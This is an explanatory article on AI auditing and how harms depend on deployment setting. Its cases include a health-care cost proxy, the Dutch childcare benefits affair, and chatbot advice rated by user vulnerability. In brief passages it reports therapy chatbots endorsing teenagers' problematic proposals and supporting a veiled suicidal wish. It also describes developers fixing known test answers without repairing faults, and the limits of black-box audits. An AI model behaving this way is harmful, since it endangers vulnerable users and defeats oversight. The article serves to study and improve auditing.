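# Social context in AI auditing: how harms depend on where a system is used, and who should assess them

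## What an AI audit is and what is meant by social context

An AI audit is a systematic check of an artificial intelligence (AI) system against stated claims, expectations or standards, by people separate from those who built it. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, scores defendants' risk of reoffending, recognises faces or ranks search results, and more recently they have examined chatbots. Some auditors work for the company that made the system or for a firm it hired. Others are journalists, academics or campaigners acting without the company's invitation.

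One early case involved SABRE, a computer system that American Airlines developed in 1960 and travel agents used to book flights. Rival airlines noticed that flights were often missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts the case in an interview, Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), and counts the rivals' work among the earliest known AI audits. According to *Auditing AI* (2026), a book review on the website of the scholarly network HASTAC, the airline's president did not dispute the bias and told the board that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. SABRE worked as its owner intended, so a test against the owner's specification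 would have found no fault. Outsiders found one because they judged the system by a different standard, that flight search results should not favour one airline.

Metaxa is one of eleven policy makers, lawyers, computer scientists and scholars who wrote the book under review, also called *Auditing AI*, as the Marquand House Collective. MIT Press published it in 2026. *Auditing AI* (2026), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says the book aims to convince readers that AI systems need robust audits and to show them how to interpret and act on one. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes the book's definition of an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system.

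Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit more strictly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. An engineer testing their own system during development is not independent, but a separate team at the same company can be. The definition also excludes studies of hypothetical models trained only for a paper, because they have no real target, and studies of fairness in the abstract that have no bearing on any judgement about a technology in use.

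*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also uses "audit" for third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, which examines the company's conduct as much as any single product.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and impact assessments

People in the field often use these terms interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*. The methods overlap, but the exercises differ mostly in their purpose.

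A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Someone still has to decide whether the score is good enough for a given use. Evaluation is broader, and *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the practice of measuring a system's performance or impact. In a directed evaluation, the evaluator picks a target, such as a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against a baseline such as "fair" or "safe enough". A product team can do this with its own product, and Diakopoulos would reserve the word "evaluation" for that case. An audit may include several evaluations and may also examine documents and how an organisation governs its systems.

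An impact assessment comes earlier than an audit. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes it as an inquiry, before deployment, into how a system will affect people or society, for better or worse. Audits may also start before deployment, but they need an actual system to examine, while an impact assessment is a forecast.

A recent audit by Metaxa's group shows how an average score can hide large differences between places. The group compiled the abortion law of every US state, asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude many questions that real people might ask, and compared thousands of answers with the law. Average accuracy across the 50 states was about 78%, but it was 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota, and the chatbots generally did worse where the law was more restrictive. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that, on a conservative estimate from national pregnancy data,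 more than 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time. Because the estimate is based on pregnancies, it indicates how many people could be misled, not how many were. For a user in North Dakota, the figure for their state matters more than the average, and the group found it because it considered where users live.

Bogen sorts all these exercises by how broad their questions are, from open exploration of any harm a system might do to a single measurement against a defined threshold. Narrow questions have a practical advantage because failing a threshold can trigger a repair or keep a product off the market. But a narrow audit depends on someone having already found the right harm to measure, so Bogen warns against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry.

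### First-, second- and third-party audits

Auditors are usually classified by their relationship to the organisation they audit. Groves and colleagues define a first-party audit as an organisation's assessment of its own products, a second-party audit as an assessment by a contractor it hires, and a third-party audit as an assessment by an outsider with no such contract.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, gives examples of each. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. This first-party finding made headlines in 2018, which was unusual. Internal auditors have good access to the system, but their employers seldom publish what they find. The researchers Wilson and Mislove worked under contract when they examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. The news organisation ProPublica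 had no contract with Northpointe when it showed that a score the company sold to predict reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

The labels for different kinds of auditor are not settled. pymetrics marketed its audit as a "third-party" one, although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors, and many researchers objected in an open letter. The company's usage had some precedent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a convention in which a second-party auditor acts for the other side of a contract, such as a public body buying the software, and a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent firm engaged for the job. Under it, investigations by journalists, academics and non-profit groups would not count as audits at all. Birhane and colleagues instead call any auditor with a contractual tie to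 the target "internal". Groves and colleagues base their definitions on whether a contract exists, which is at least a plain fact, though they too concede that the line between second and third party can blur in practice.

### Origins in studies of discrimination

AI auditors have borrowed from finance, aerospace, computer security and clinical trials. Audits for discrimination also have a more specific origin in social science. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces them to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to document race relations. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so these groups had to rely on persuasion, using evidence of discrimination. In a "community self-survey", residents collected the data themselves through interviews, with training and support from researchers. The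 organisers believed that people would trust these findings more and be more willing to act on them.

By the 1970s, audits had become a way of enforcing civil rights law. The Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits of the housing market, which community groups and local researchers ran together. They used matched testers, two people who differed in race but were as alike as possible in age, appearance and background story. Both testers went through the same process of looking for a home. If an agent treated them differently, race was the most likely reason.

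Testers are expensive, however, and no two people match perfectly. Universities also gave little reward for community partnerships and came to expect more statistical rigour, while applications for jobs and homes moved online. Researchers therefore turned to correspondence studies, in which they send fictitious applications that vary in a single respect. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements and found a gap of about 50% in callbacks between otherwise equal Black and white applicants.

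Running studies on paper gave researchers more control and scale, but it left no role for members of the community, and no one involved could describe being turned down. These studies also capture only what Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" of the process. They cite an analysis of over 100 audit studies of hiring, of which only 13 went as far as the job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback. When researchers send the matched applications to different employers, they can estimate how much discrimination there is in a labour market but cannot identify any individual employer who discriminates.

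Algorithm audits fix the last of these defects because they usually concern one identifiable system, but they have mostly given up the experimental controls. Many algorithms in hiring and similar fields do not take race or gender as an input, so auditors compare how outcomes or accuracy differ between groups in a dataset. The result then depends on whom the data describe. Auditors may find no gap among the people in the training data, yet there may be one among the people the system is later used on. Vecchione and colleagues criticize a 2020 audit of HireVue, another seller of candidate screening, for reporting no bias without giving details of the dataset behind that finding.

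Algorithm audits also did not automatically keep the early practice of partnering with communities. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits and excluded nine other papers because they dealt with how people experience or perceive a system. This is consistent with defining an audit as a study of a machine's behaviour, but it leaves out the kind of evidence that the self-surveys were designed to gather. Birhane and colleagues use a broader definition that includes "ecosystem" audits. Their example is a study that examined child-welfare algorithms through workshops with front-line workers and affected families.

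### The setting and the people in it

The setting of an AI system is the place and institution where it is used, the people involved, the purpose it serves, and the rules that apply. Social context is the social part of that setting, such as who has power over whom, how far users trust the output, and what happens to a person after a mistake. Researchers call an approach sociotechnical when it treats the technology and the people and institutions around it as one system.

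The parties involved in an audit can include a developer, a deployer and affected people, as a dispute over Amazon's face recognition product shows. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through the product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold at 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default. Amazon was the developer, the organisation that builds a model or product. A police department that adopted the product would be the deployer, the organisation that uses a system on real people or tasks. Affected people are those whose lives the outputs change, whether or not they use the system. Here, that means anyone whose face the software might match to a mugshot.

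Both sides could be right about the software. They disagreed about how a deployer would use it, which accuracy figures at either threshold cannot show. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing under actual conditions and note that police departments have fed such systems composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes.

### Three levels of examination

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three levels at which a system can be examined, using misinformation as their example. At the capability level, evaluators test the model and its components and can learn how often it produces false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who reads them, for what purpose, and whether the application marks them as machine-made. Evaluators therefore need to study real users at the second level, human interaction, preferably where the system is used. At the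 third level, systemic impact, they examine what happens to public knowledge or trust in the media once many people use the system. These effects depend on norms for sharing information and on whether fact-checking institutions exist.

The levels are not ranked by importance, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. The boundaries between them are gradual. For instance, if a system works worse for one group of users, that may be an early sign of unequal effects across society. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed evaluations in 2023 and found that most were at the level of capability.

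### Kinds of harm

Auditors also need names for the harms a system can cause. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorts the harms they describe into five kinds.

| Kind of harm | What happens | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | People lose opportunities, resources or money | Advertisers target housing advertisements by race, so minority buyers see fewer homes |
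| Representational | A system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group | Searches for Black-identifying first names bring up more advertisements with the word "arrest" |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's control, health or privacy | A woman leaves a controlling partner and discovers a second person using her car's app |
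| Societal | Effects build up across knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts create an illusion of mass agreement |

One system can cause several of these harms at once. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects academic writing with a largely Eurocentric outlook and leaves out the work of community advocates. They also acknowledge that practitioners who rely on the list may stop imagining harms it does not contain.

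The kinds of harm also differ in how easily an auditor can assess them. Anyone with recordings and transcripts can compute a speech recogniser's error rates. In the case of the car, the app may have worked as designed, and the danger came from the history between two people. Someone who has worked with victims of stalking would probably think of that danger before an engineer would. Societal harms often do not come from a single incident, and Birhane and colleagues accept that audits cannot assess some of them. Anyone who commissions or conducts an audit therefore has to ask how the setting changes what the audit must examine and who is fit to examine it.

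## Why the same system does different harm in different settings

Two organisations can run identical software and cause very different amounts of harm. One may use a score for a purpose it does not fit, or apply a test to a group in which the condition is very rare. It may punish people in cases where the other would send them a letter. Staff may trust the output in one organisation and ignore it in the other, and the people who use the system may also differ. An auditor who has only the model's error rates would miss most of these differences.

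### The system predicts a stand-in

Developers often train a system on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing they care about. The best-documented case comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers run care management programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so many hospitals and insurers use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product.

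The researchers could see the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health, a level of access outside auditors rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified for the program anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

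The program was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, even though race was not an input.

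The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year than a white patient's. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, including transport, demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of the lower spending, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost, and therefore the cut-off.

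To see how this affected admissions, the researchers simulated swapping patients near the cut-off. If a white patient just above it had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Because many Black patients below the cut-off were sicker than white patients above it, the swaps raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

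Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. This slightly overstates what a real replacement could achieve, because the simulation sorted patients by their actual health, which a model can only predict. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share, but it remained well below the simulation's 46.5%.

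The original system would have passed a common check for discrimination. The disparate impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group, and auditors often treat a result under 0.80 as a warning. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the hospital's data and 17.7% of the people above the cut-off, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. On that measure the software appeared to favour them, and the problem shows up only when someone compares who was selected with how ill they were.

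The developer could defend its choice to predict cost. The program was partly intended to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also evaluated the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A trial version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

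Whether the proxy does harm depends on how the score is used. An insurer setting aside money for next year's bills could have used the original score without this problem, since its cost predictions were about right for both groups. In a country where equally ill people received equal care, cost would be a better guide to need. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to name the proxies in a system and record who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered.

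### The condition is common in one place and rare in another

A system with the right target can still produce mostly false alarms when few people have the condition it looks for. Suppose a test catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Two agencies each run it on 10,000 people. At the first, 20% of people are true cases, and at the second, 1% are.

| | 20% are true cases | 1% are true cases |
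|---|---|---|
| True cases | 2,000 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| True cases missed | 200 | 10 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 400 | 495 |
| All flags | 2,200 | 585 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 85% |
| Share of all people classified correctly | 94% | 95% |

The share of true cases in a population is its base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the test catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

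share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

The developer can measure *s* and *f* on test data, but *p* depends on where the system is used. With these values of *s* and *f*, half of all flags are wrong when about 5.3% of people are true cases, and that share rises quickly as true cases become rarer. For 18% of the second agency's flags to be wrong, as at the first agency, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 0.2% of people who are not true cases, instead of the current 5%.

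Overall accuracy does not measure the share of flags that are wrong, and in the example it is slightly higher at the agency where that share is 85%. Test results could easily mislead an auditor if the developer tested a fraud detector on a sample with many known fraudsters and an agency then ran it on every claimant.

The first agency may still do more harm if the test is for a dangerous disease and a flag leads to a cheap second test, because it misses 200 true cases and the second agency misses only 10. The example holds *s* and *f* constant, but in practice they would probably change too, because the two populations differ in more than their base rates.

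### The institution decides what a flag means

Suppose the second agency sends everyone it flags a letter asking them to check their details. The 495 people flagged in error spend a few minutes checking, and some may lose sleep over it. If the agency stops their benefits instead, some of them will be unable to pay the rent.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how serious the consequences can be. Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to select applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high.

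The authority could suspend payments during an investigation. If a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution or could not document it, the authority could reclaim the allowance for the entire year. Some families received demands for tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom the authority judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many fell into severe debt. A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

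Some families got into trouble without a high score from the model, because a fraud team also investigated all the clients of particular childminding agencies together. The repayment rule came from the authority's strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. Auditors of the model would have had good reason to object to the citizenship input, but they could have missed the rule that turned a paperwork error into a family's ruin, because it was not part of the software. If the authority had sent reminder letters instead, the same model would still have singled out non-citizens unfairly, but a wrong flag would have done far less harm.

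A flag can also do harm when no help follows it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two tools in a large public education system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, and the other looks for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of pupils reading and speaking. Neither is meant to diagnose. A high score is supposed to lead to a referral, so if a school has no one to refer the child to, the child may be labelled without getting any help.

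Both tools worked well enough technically, but both stalled before wide use. Schools needed staff who could act on the results, and the education system had to settle the legal basis for sharing data related to pupils' health. For the speech tool, internal reviewers also required procedures to avoid stigmatising labels and limits on who could see the risk scores. The three researchers work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre. They offer the projects as examples and did not measure what happened to pupils. Their account is still useful to auditors because it lists conditions to check before a school starts flagging children.

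### Staff follow, ignore or override the score

Organisations often respond to concerns about errors by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The amount of protection this gives depends on how that person uses the score.

In the health-care case, doctors had the patients' records and some freedom to depart from the software. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each band of scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, although the simulations leave out administrative and personal reasons a patient might not enrol.

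Other professionals give scores much less attention. In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), sociologist Angèle Christin found that staff in criminal courts and newsrooms resisted algorithms by stalling, gaming the inputs and openly criticising the tools. In a court where judges hardly use the risk score, auditing its errors may reveal little about who goes to jail.

Staff may also override a score for some people more than for others. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override that default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The decisions would therefore have been racially biased even with unbiased scores.

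Overrides can also protect people. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the family to check it against, while Dutch officials who received a high score without a reason were less able to check theirs. These cases come from very different services and cannot isolate the cause, but they suggest that an auditor should ask what staff can see besides the score, and then look at which scores they overrule.

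### The same answer reaches different users

A general-purpose chatbot may give the same financial advice to someone with savings and to someone in debt. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models at the time. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a user profile. Health care and finance professionals had written the profiles to represent people of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

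Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored 5 to 6 for users of low vulnerability but 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. For users of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4, while the score for financial advice stayed roughly the same.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question, but this did not close the gap. That was true both for the facts users said they were most likely to mention and for the ones professionals considered most relevant to safe advice.

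The main weakness is the judge model, whose ratings Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check against those of human experts. A model given details of a user's debts and illness might rate almost any answer lower. The researchers are partly reassured that the pattern held for all three chatbots and both subjects, but the same judge rated everything, so its bias could have produced that consistency.

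### Warmth, role-play and young people

With companion chatbots, the behaviour in question is often warmth. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two short conversations to 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Both conversations were about a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas, and the chatbot gave much the same advice in each. In one, it spoke like a friend and promised to be "always here to listen". In the other, it was supportive but reminded the pupil that AI has no feelings.

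About 67% of the children who gave a preference chose the friendly chatbot, compared with 53% of parents. The children felt emotionally closer to it, rating it 3.6 out of 5 against 2.8 for the plainer one, but did not find it significantly more helpful. Children who preferred the friendly chatbot had more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the plainer one, and their parents reported poorer family relationships.

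This is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because the children read a conversation instead of having one, and the study measured which style they liked, not how it affected them. On the anxiety scale, where the average for young people is 50, those who preferred the friendly style were close to average at 51, and those who preferred the plain style were calmer than average at 45. Still, if a friendly manner does encourage dependence, these results suggest that it would appeal most to children with less support elsewhere.

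*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small pilot study, tested ten therapy and companion chatbots by having simulated teenagers put six highly problematic proposals to each. The chatbots endorsed the proposals almost a third of the time. All ten responded at once to an explicit mention of suicide or violence. But when a simulated girl with depression spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity", three missed the meaning and supported the idea. The same reply could be harmless to an adult playing a fantasy game. The words are similar in both cases, so a filter that looks for dangerous words would have trouble telling them apart.

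Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, followed real users for longer. They built a platform modelled on Character.ai, where people chat with fictional characters. The 102 participants, all adults who had used such services before, used the platform for a week and then stopped for a week. The researchers sorted them into four groups by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood generally rose during a session in every group, although the rise was not statistically significant in the mainly anxious group. Over the week, the 57 healthy users stayed fairly stable, while mood in the anxious group declined. Ten users with mild distress had fewer symptoms of depression while they used the chatbots and more again after they stopped.

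The groups are very small, and the study had no comparison group of people who did not use a chatbot. The relapse among the ten mildly distressed users is particularly uncertain. The paper reports a p-value of 0.040, but the test statistic beside it, 1.05, would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29, which means the result could easily be due to chance. Deng and colleagues also excluded people with serious current mental health conditions, so the study cannot show what happens to the users one might worry about most.

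In its conversation logs, an automatic filter flagged 24% of exchanges with healthy users, mostly for violence or harassment, and between 6% and 11% in the other three groups. An auditor who counted flagged content would have concluded that the healthy users faced the greatest risk, even though some of that content may have been just violent fiction.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers still have little evidence from studies that follow young users over time. Parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) distinguished safe from harmful conversations partly by the young person's age, maturity and intentions, which a transcript may not reveal.

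Developers could try to detect vulnerable users automatically, but the base rate matters again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, then among a million users it would flag 1,350 correctly and nearly 50,000 in error, so about 97% of its flags would be wrong. That might be acceptable if the chatbot merely suggested a break, but it would be much harder to accept if the company locked the account or called the user's family.

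### Five errors of abstraction

Computer scientists usually simplify a problem by describing a system in terms of its inputs, outputs and the relation between them. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that this habit leads people who want to build fair systems into five errors, or "traps". Most of the cases above involve at least one of these errors.

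| Error | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | They examine the model and leave out the people and institutions that act on its output | An auditor tests the Dutch risk model and ignores the repayment rule |
| Portability | They move a system to a new setting and assume it will work as before | An agency buys a test that works where 20% of people are true cases and uses it where 1% are |
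| Formalism | They let a formula stand for the full meaning of a social idea such as fairness | A hospital treats a care score as fair because it predicts cost equally well for two groups |
| Ripple effect | They overlook how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it | A lonely user comes to prefer a chatbot to other people |
| Solutionism | They do not ask whether technology is the right answer | A school system screens pupils when it has nobody to help those it flags |

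The errors match the mechanisms only loosely. The health-care proxy is also a framing error, because the developer did not account for unequal access to care. When judges override scores unevenly, an auditor who studies only the scores has framed the problem too narrowly, but the overrides may also be a ripple effect if the scores changed how judges think about their own responsibility. Rating a chatbot's advice for an average user is close to a portability error, although Selbst and colleagues wrote about fairness in machine learning before such chatbots existed.

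Solutionism concerns an earlier decision, whether to use a system at all, so it has no separate mechanism in this list. A more accurate risk model would not have made the Dutch repayment rule fair, and might have helped the authority apply the rule to more families.

Developers need abstraction to reuse software, and auditors need it too. An auditor who treated every office as unique could never compare two systems, and no audit can describe an entire society. But an auditor who leaves out part of a system's setting should have a reason to think that it does not change who gets hurt.

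### What auditors can assess without a setting

Some properties of a system exist before anyone deploys it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from Solaiman and colleagues (2023) between base-level evaluations and evaluations of people and society. Base-level evaluations examine a model independently of any deployment, including its energy use, memorised private data, financial cost and the working conditions of the people who label its data. Evaluations of people and society examine effects that depend on deployment, such as inequality, loss of trust and changes in work.

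There is a strong case for testing as much as possible at the base level, especially for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. One developer may supply thousands of deployers, most of whom could not run such tests themselves. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back. The first serious misuse could be so harmful that waiting to observe it in a real setting would be reckless. A model that cannot help with a task cannot do so in any setting, though testers have to allow for users who add tools or train the model further.

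An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sets out this position and the case against it, and finds many of the criticisms of direct governance of models "compelling". The essay argues that people who work on AI safety too often start from a capability and imagine how it might lead to harm, when they should start from the harm and work backwards. It compares this with Hurricane Katrina, in which nearly 1,400 people died. After a levee broke in New Orleans, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

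The comparison works well for harms with many causes, such as the Dutch affair. It works less well as an argument against testing for dangerous capabilities, since a city with poor public services still needs a levee. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses safety engineering's distinction between a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, and the harm people actually suffer. Tests before deployment can find hazards and sometimes remove them. How much harm a remaining hazard does depends on who has access to the system, what they could already do without it and how well others can defend themselves.

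Energy use is the easiest property to separate from the setting, but the separation is incomplete. The energy used to train a model is fixed once training ends, and a developer with the right records can report it. The energy needed to run the model depends on how many people use it and for what, and the resulting emissions depend on where the electricity comes from. Even when a property can be measured before deployment, independent auditors may be unable to measure it. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They found that only developers could report authoritatively on infrastructure and costs, and that developers' reporting on environmental impact was sparse and declining.

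Testers can also check for memorised data before release by trying to make a model reproduce personal details from its training text. Any leak is a defect, but leaking the home address of someone hiding from a violent partner can do far more harm than leaking a company's old office number. A count of memorised items doesn't measure that difference.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that bias depends on deployment, but they include it among the base-level properties because tests of a model's associations can give an early warning. Such tests need few resources, and a developer that finds its model attaching insults to a nationality does not need to wait for a deployer to confirm the problem. The tests help less with a system like the health-care score, whose predictions of cost were about equally good for Black and white patients. To see the bias before deployment, a tester would have had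 to know that hospitals would use those predictions to decide who got extra care.

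## Deciding whether to audit the model, the product or the whole decision process

Before testing, an auditor has to decide where the audited system begins and ends. If an employer uses software to find job candidates, the auditor could examine the model that matches people to vacancies, the product in which recruiters run their searches, or the whole process from the job description to the hire. This choice determines what access the auditor needs, and it can change what they conclude about the same software.

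*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, compares two studies. One ran 30,384 evaluations on pairs of résumés and found almost no effect of gender or race, apart from small effects for some combinations of model and context. The other, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found large gaps between groups inside a process whose overall result looked equal. A paired test can accurately measure a model's bias but provide little evidence about who gets a job. The review notes that the studies "ask different questions" and that neither certifies a system as fair elsewhere.

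### Three possible boundaries

*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes audits at three levels. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, including its procedures, records of design choices and who is responsible for what. A model audit tests the model after training but before anyone adapts it to a particular use. It should cover at least performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract the training data. An application audit examines a product built on the model. The auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended uses, then assesses how its outputs affect different groups of people.

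Discrimination is hard to judge at the model level, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. A model auditor may find skewed training data, but someone has to look at the application to learn whether anyone loses a job because of it. A model audit also gives the application auditor a list of weaknesses to check, and the developer can in turn use logs from applications to find what to repair.

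The governance audit in this scheme covers only the developer. *Auditing large language models* considers including companies that build on the model, but argues that there are too many for this to be practical. In hiring, that would leave out the deployer's staff, who choose the search terms and decide which candidates to put forward. An audit of the whole decision process includes those staff, their rules and their records.

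| What the auditor examines | What the audit can show | What it tends to miss | Main access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Errors, stereotyped associations, leaks of training data | How people use the outputs | The model's outputs, and for some tests its internals and training data |
| Product | How filters, settings and the interface change the results | What staff do with the results | A working product with realistic settings |
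| Whole decision process | Who gets the job or benefit, and where groups diverge | Which component caused a gap | The deployer's records and staff |
| Developer's governance | Whether the developer looked for risks and documented its choices | Effects on particular people | The developer's documents and staff |

Other industries routinely audit how the parts of a system work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) show why in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, using the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. A test of the software alone would not have covered the pilots' training.

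AI auditors have concentrated on the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Davis and colleagues also searched 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how an AI system interacts with other components, people or systems. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 propose a method instead of applying an existing one.

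An audit may also cover less than its title suggests. One study in the review is presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but it reports only figures on the model's performance, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases the model catches. Those figures don't measure whether a doctor acts on the result.

### What auditors can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

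- With black-box access, auditors can send inputs to a system and read its outputs.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words.
- With white-box access, they can see and work with everything inside the model, and can train it further to look for hidden abilities.
- With outside-the-box access, they get information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, such as code, training data, internal test results and details of deployment.

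Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they can easily miss rare failures. They also can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter on top of it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples in which it does or doesn't. White-box access also lets them check whether the model's internal state differs between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If a classifier trained on those internal states can't tell the two groups apart, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods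 are still imperfect.

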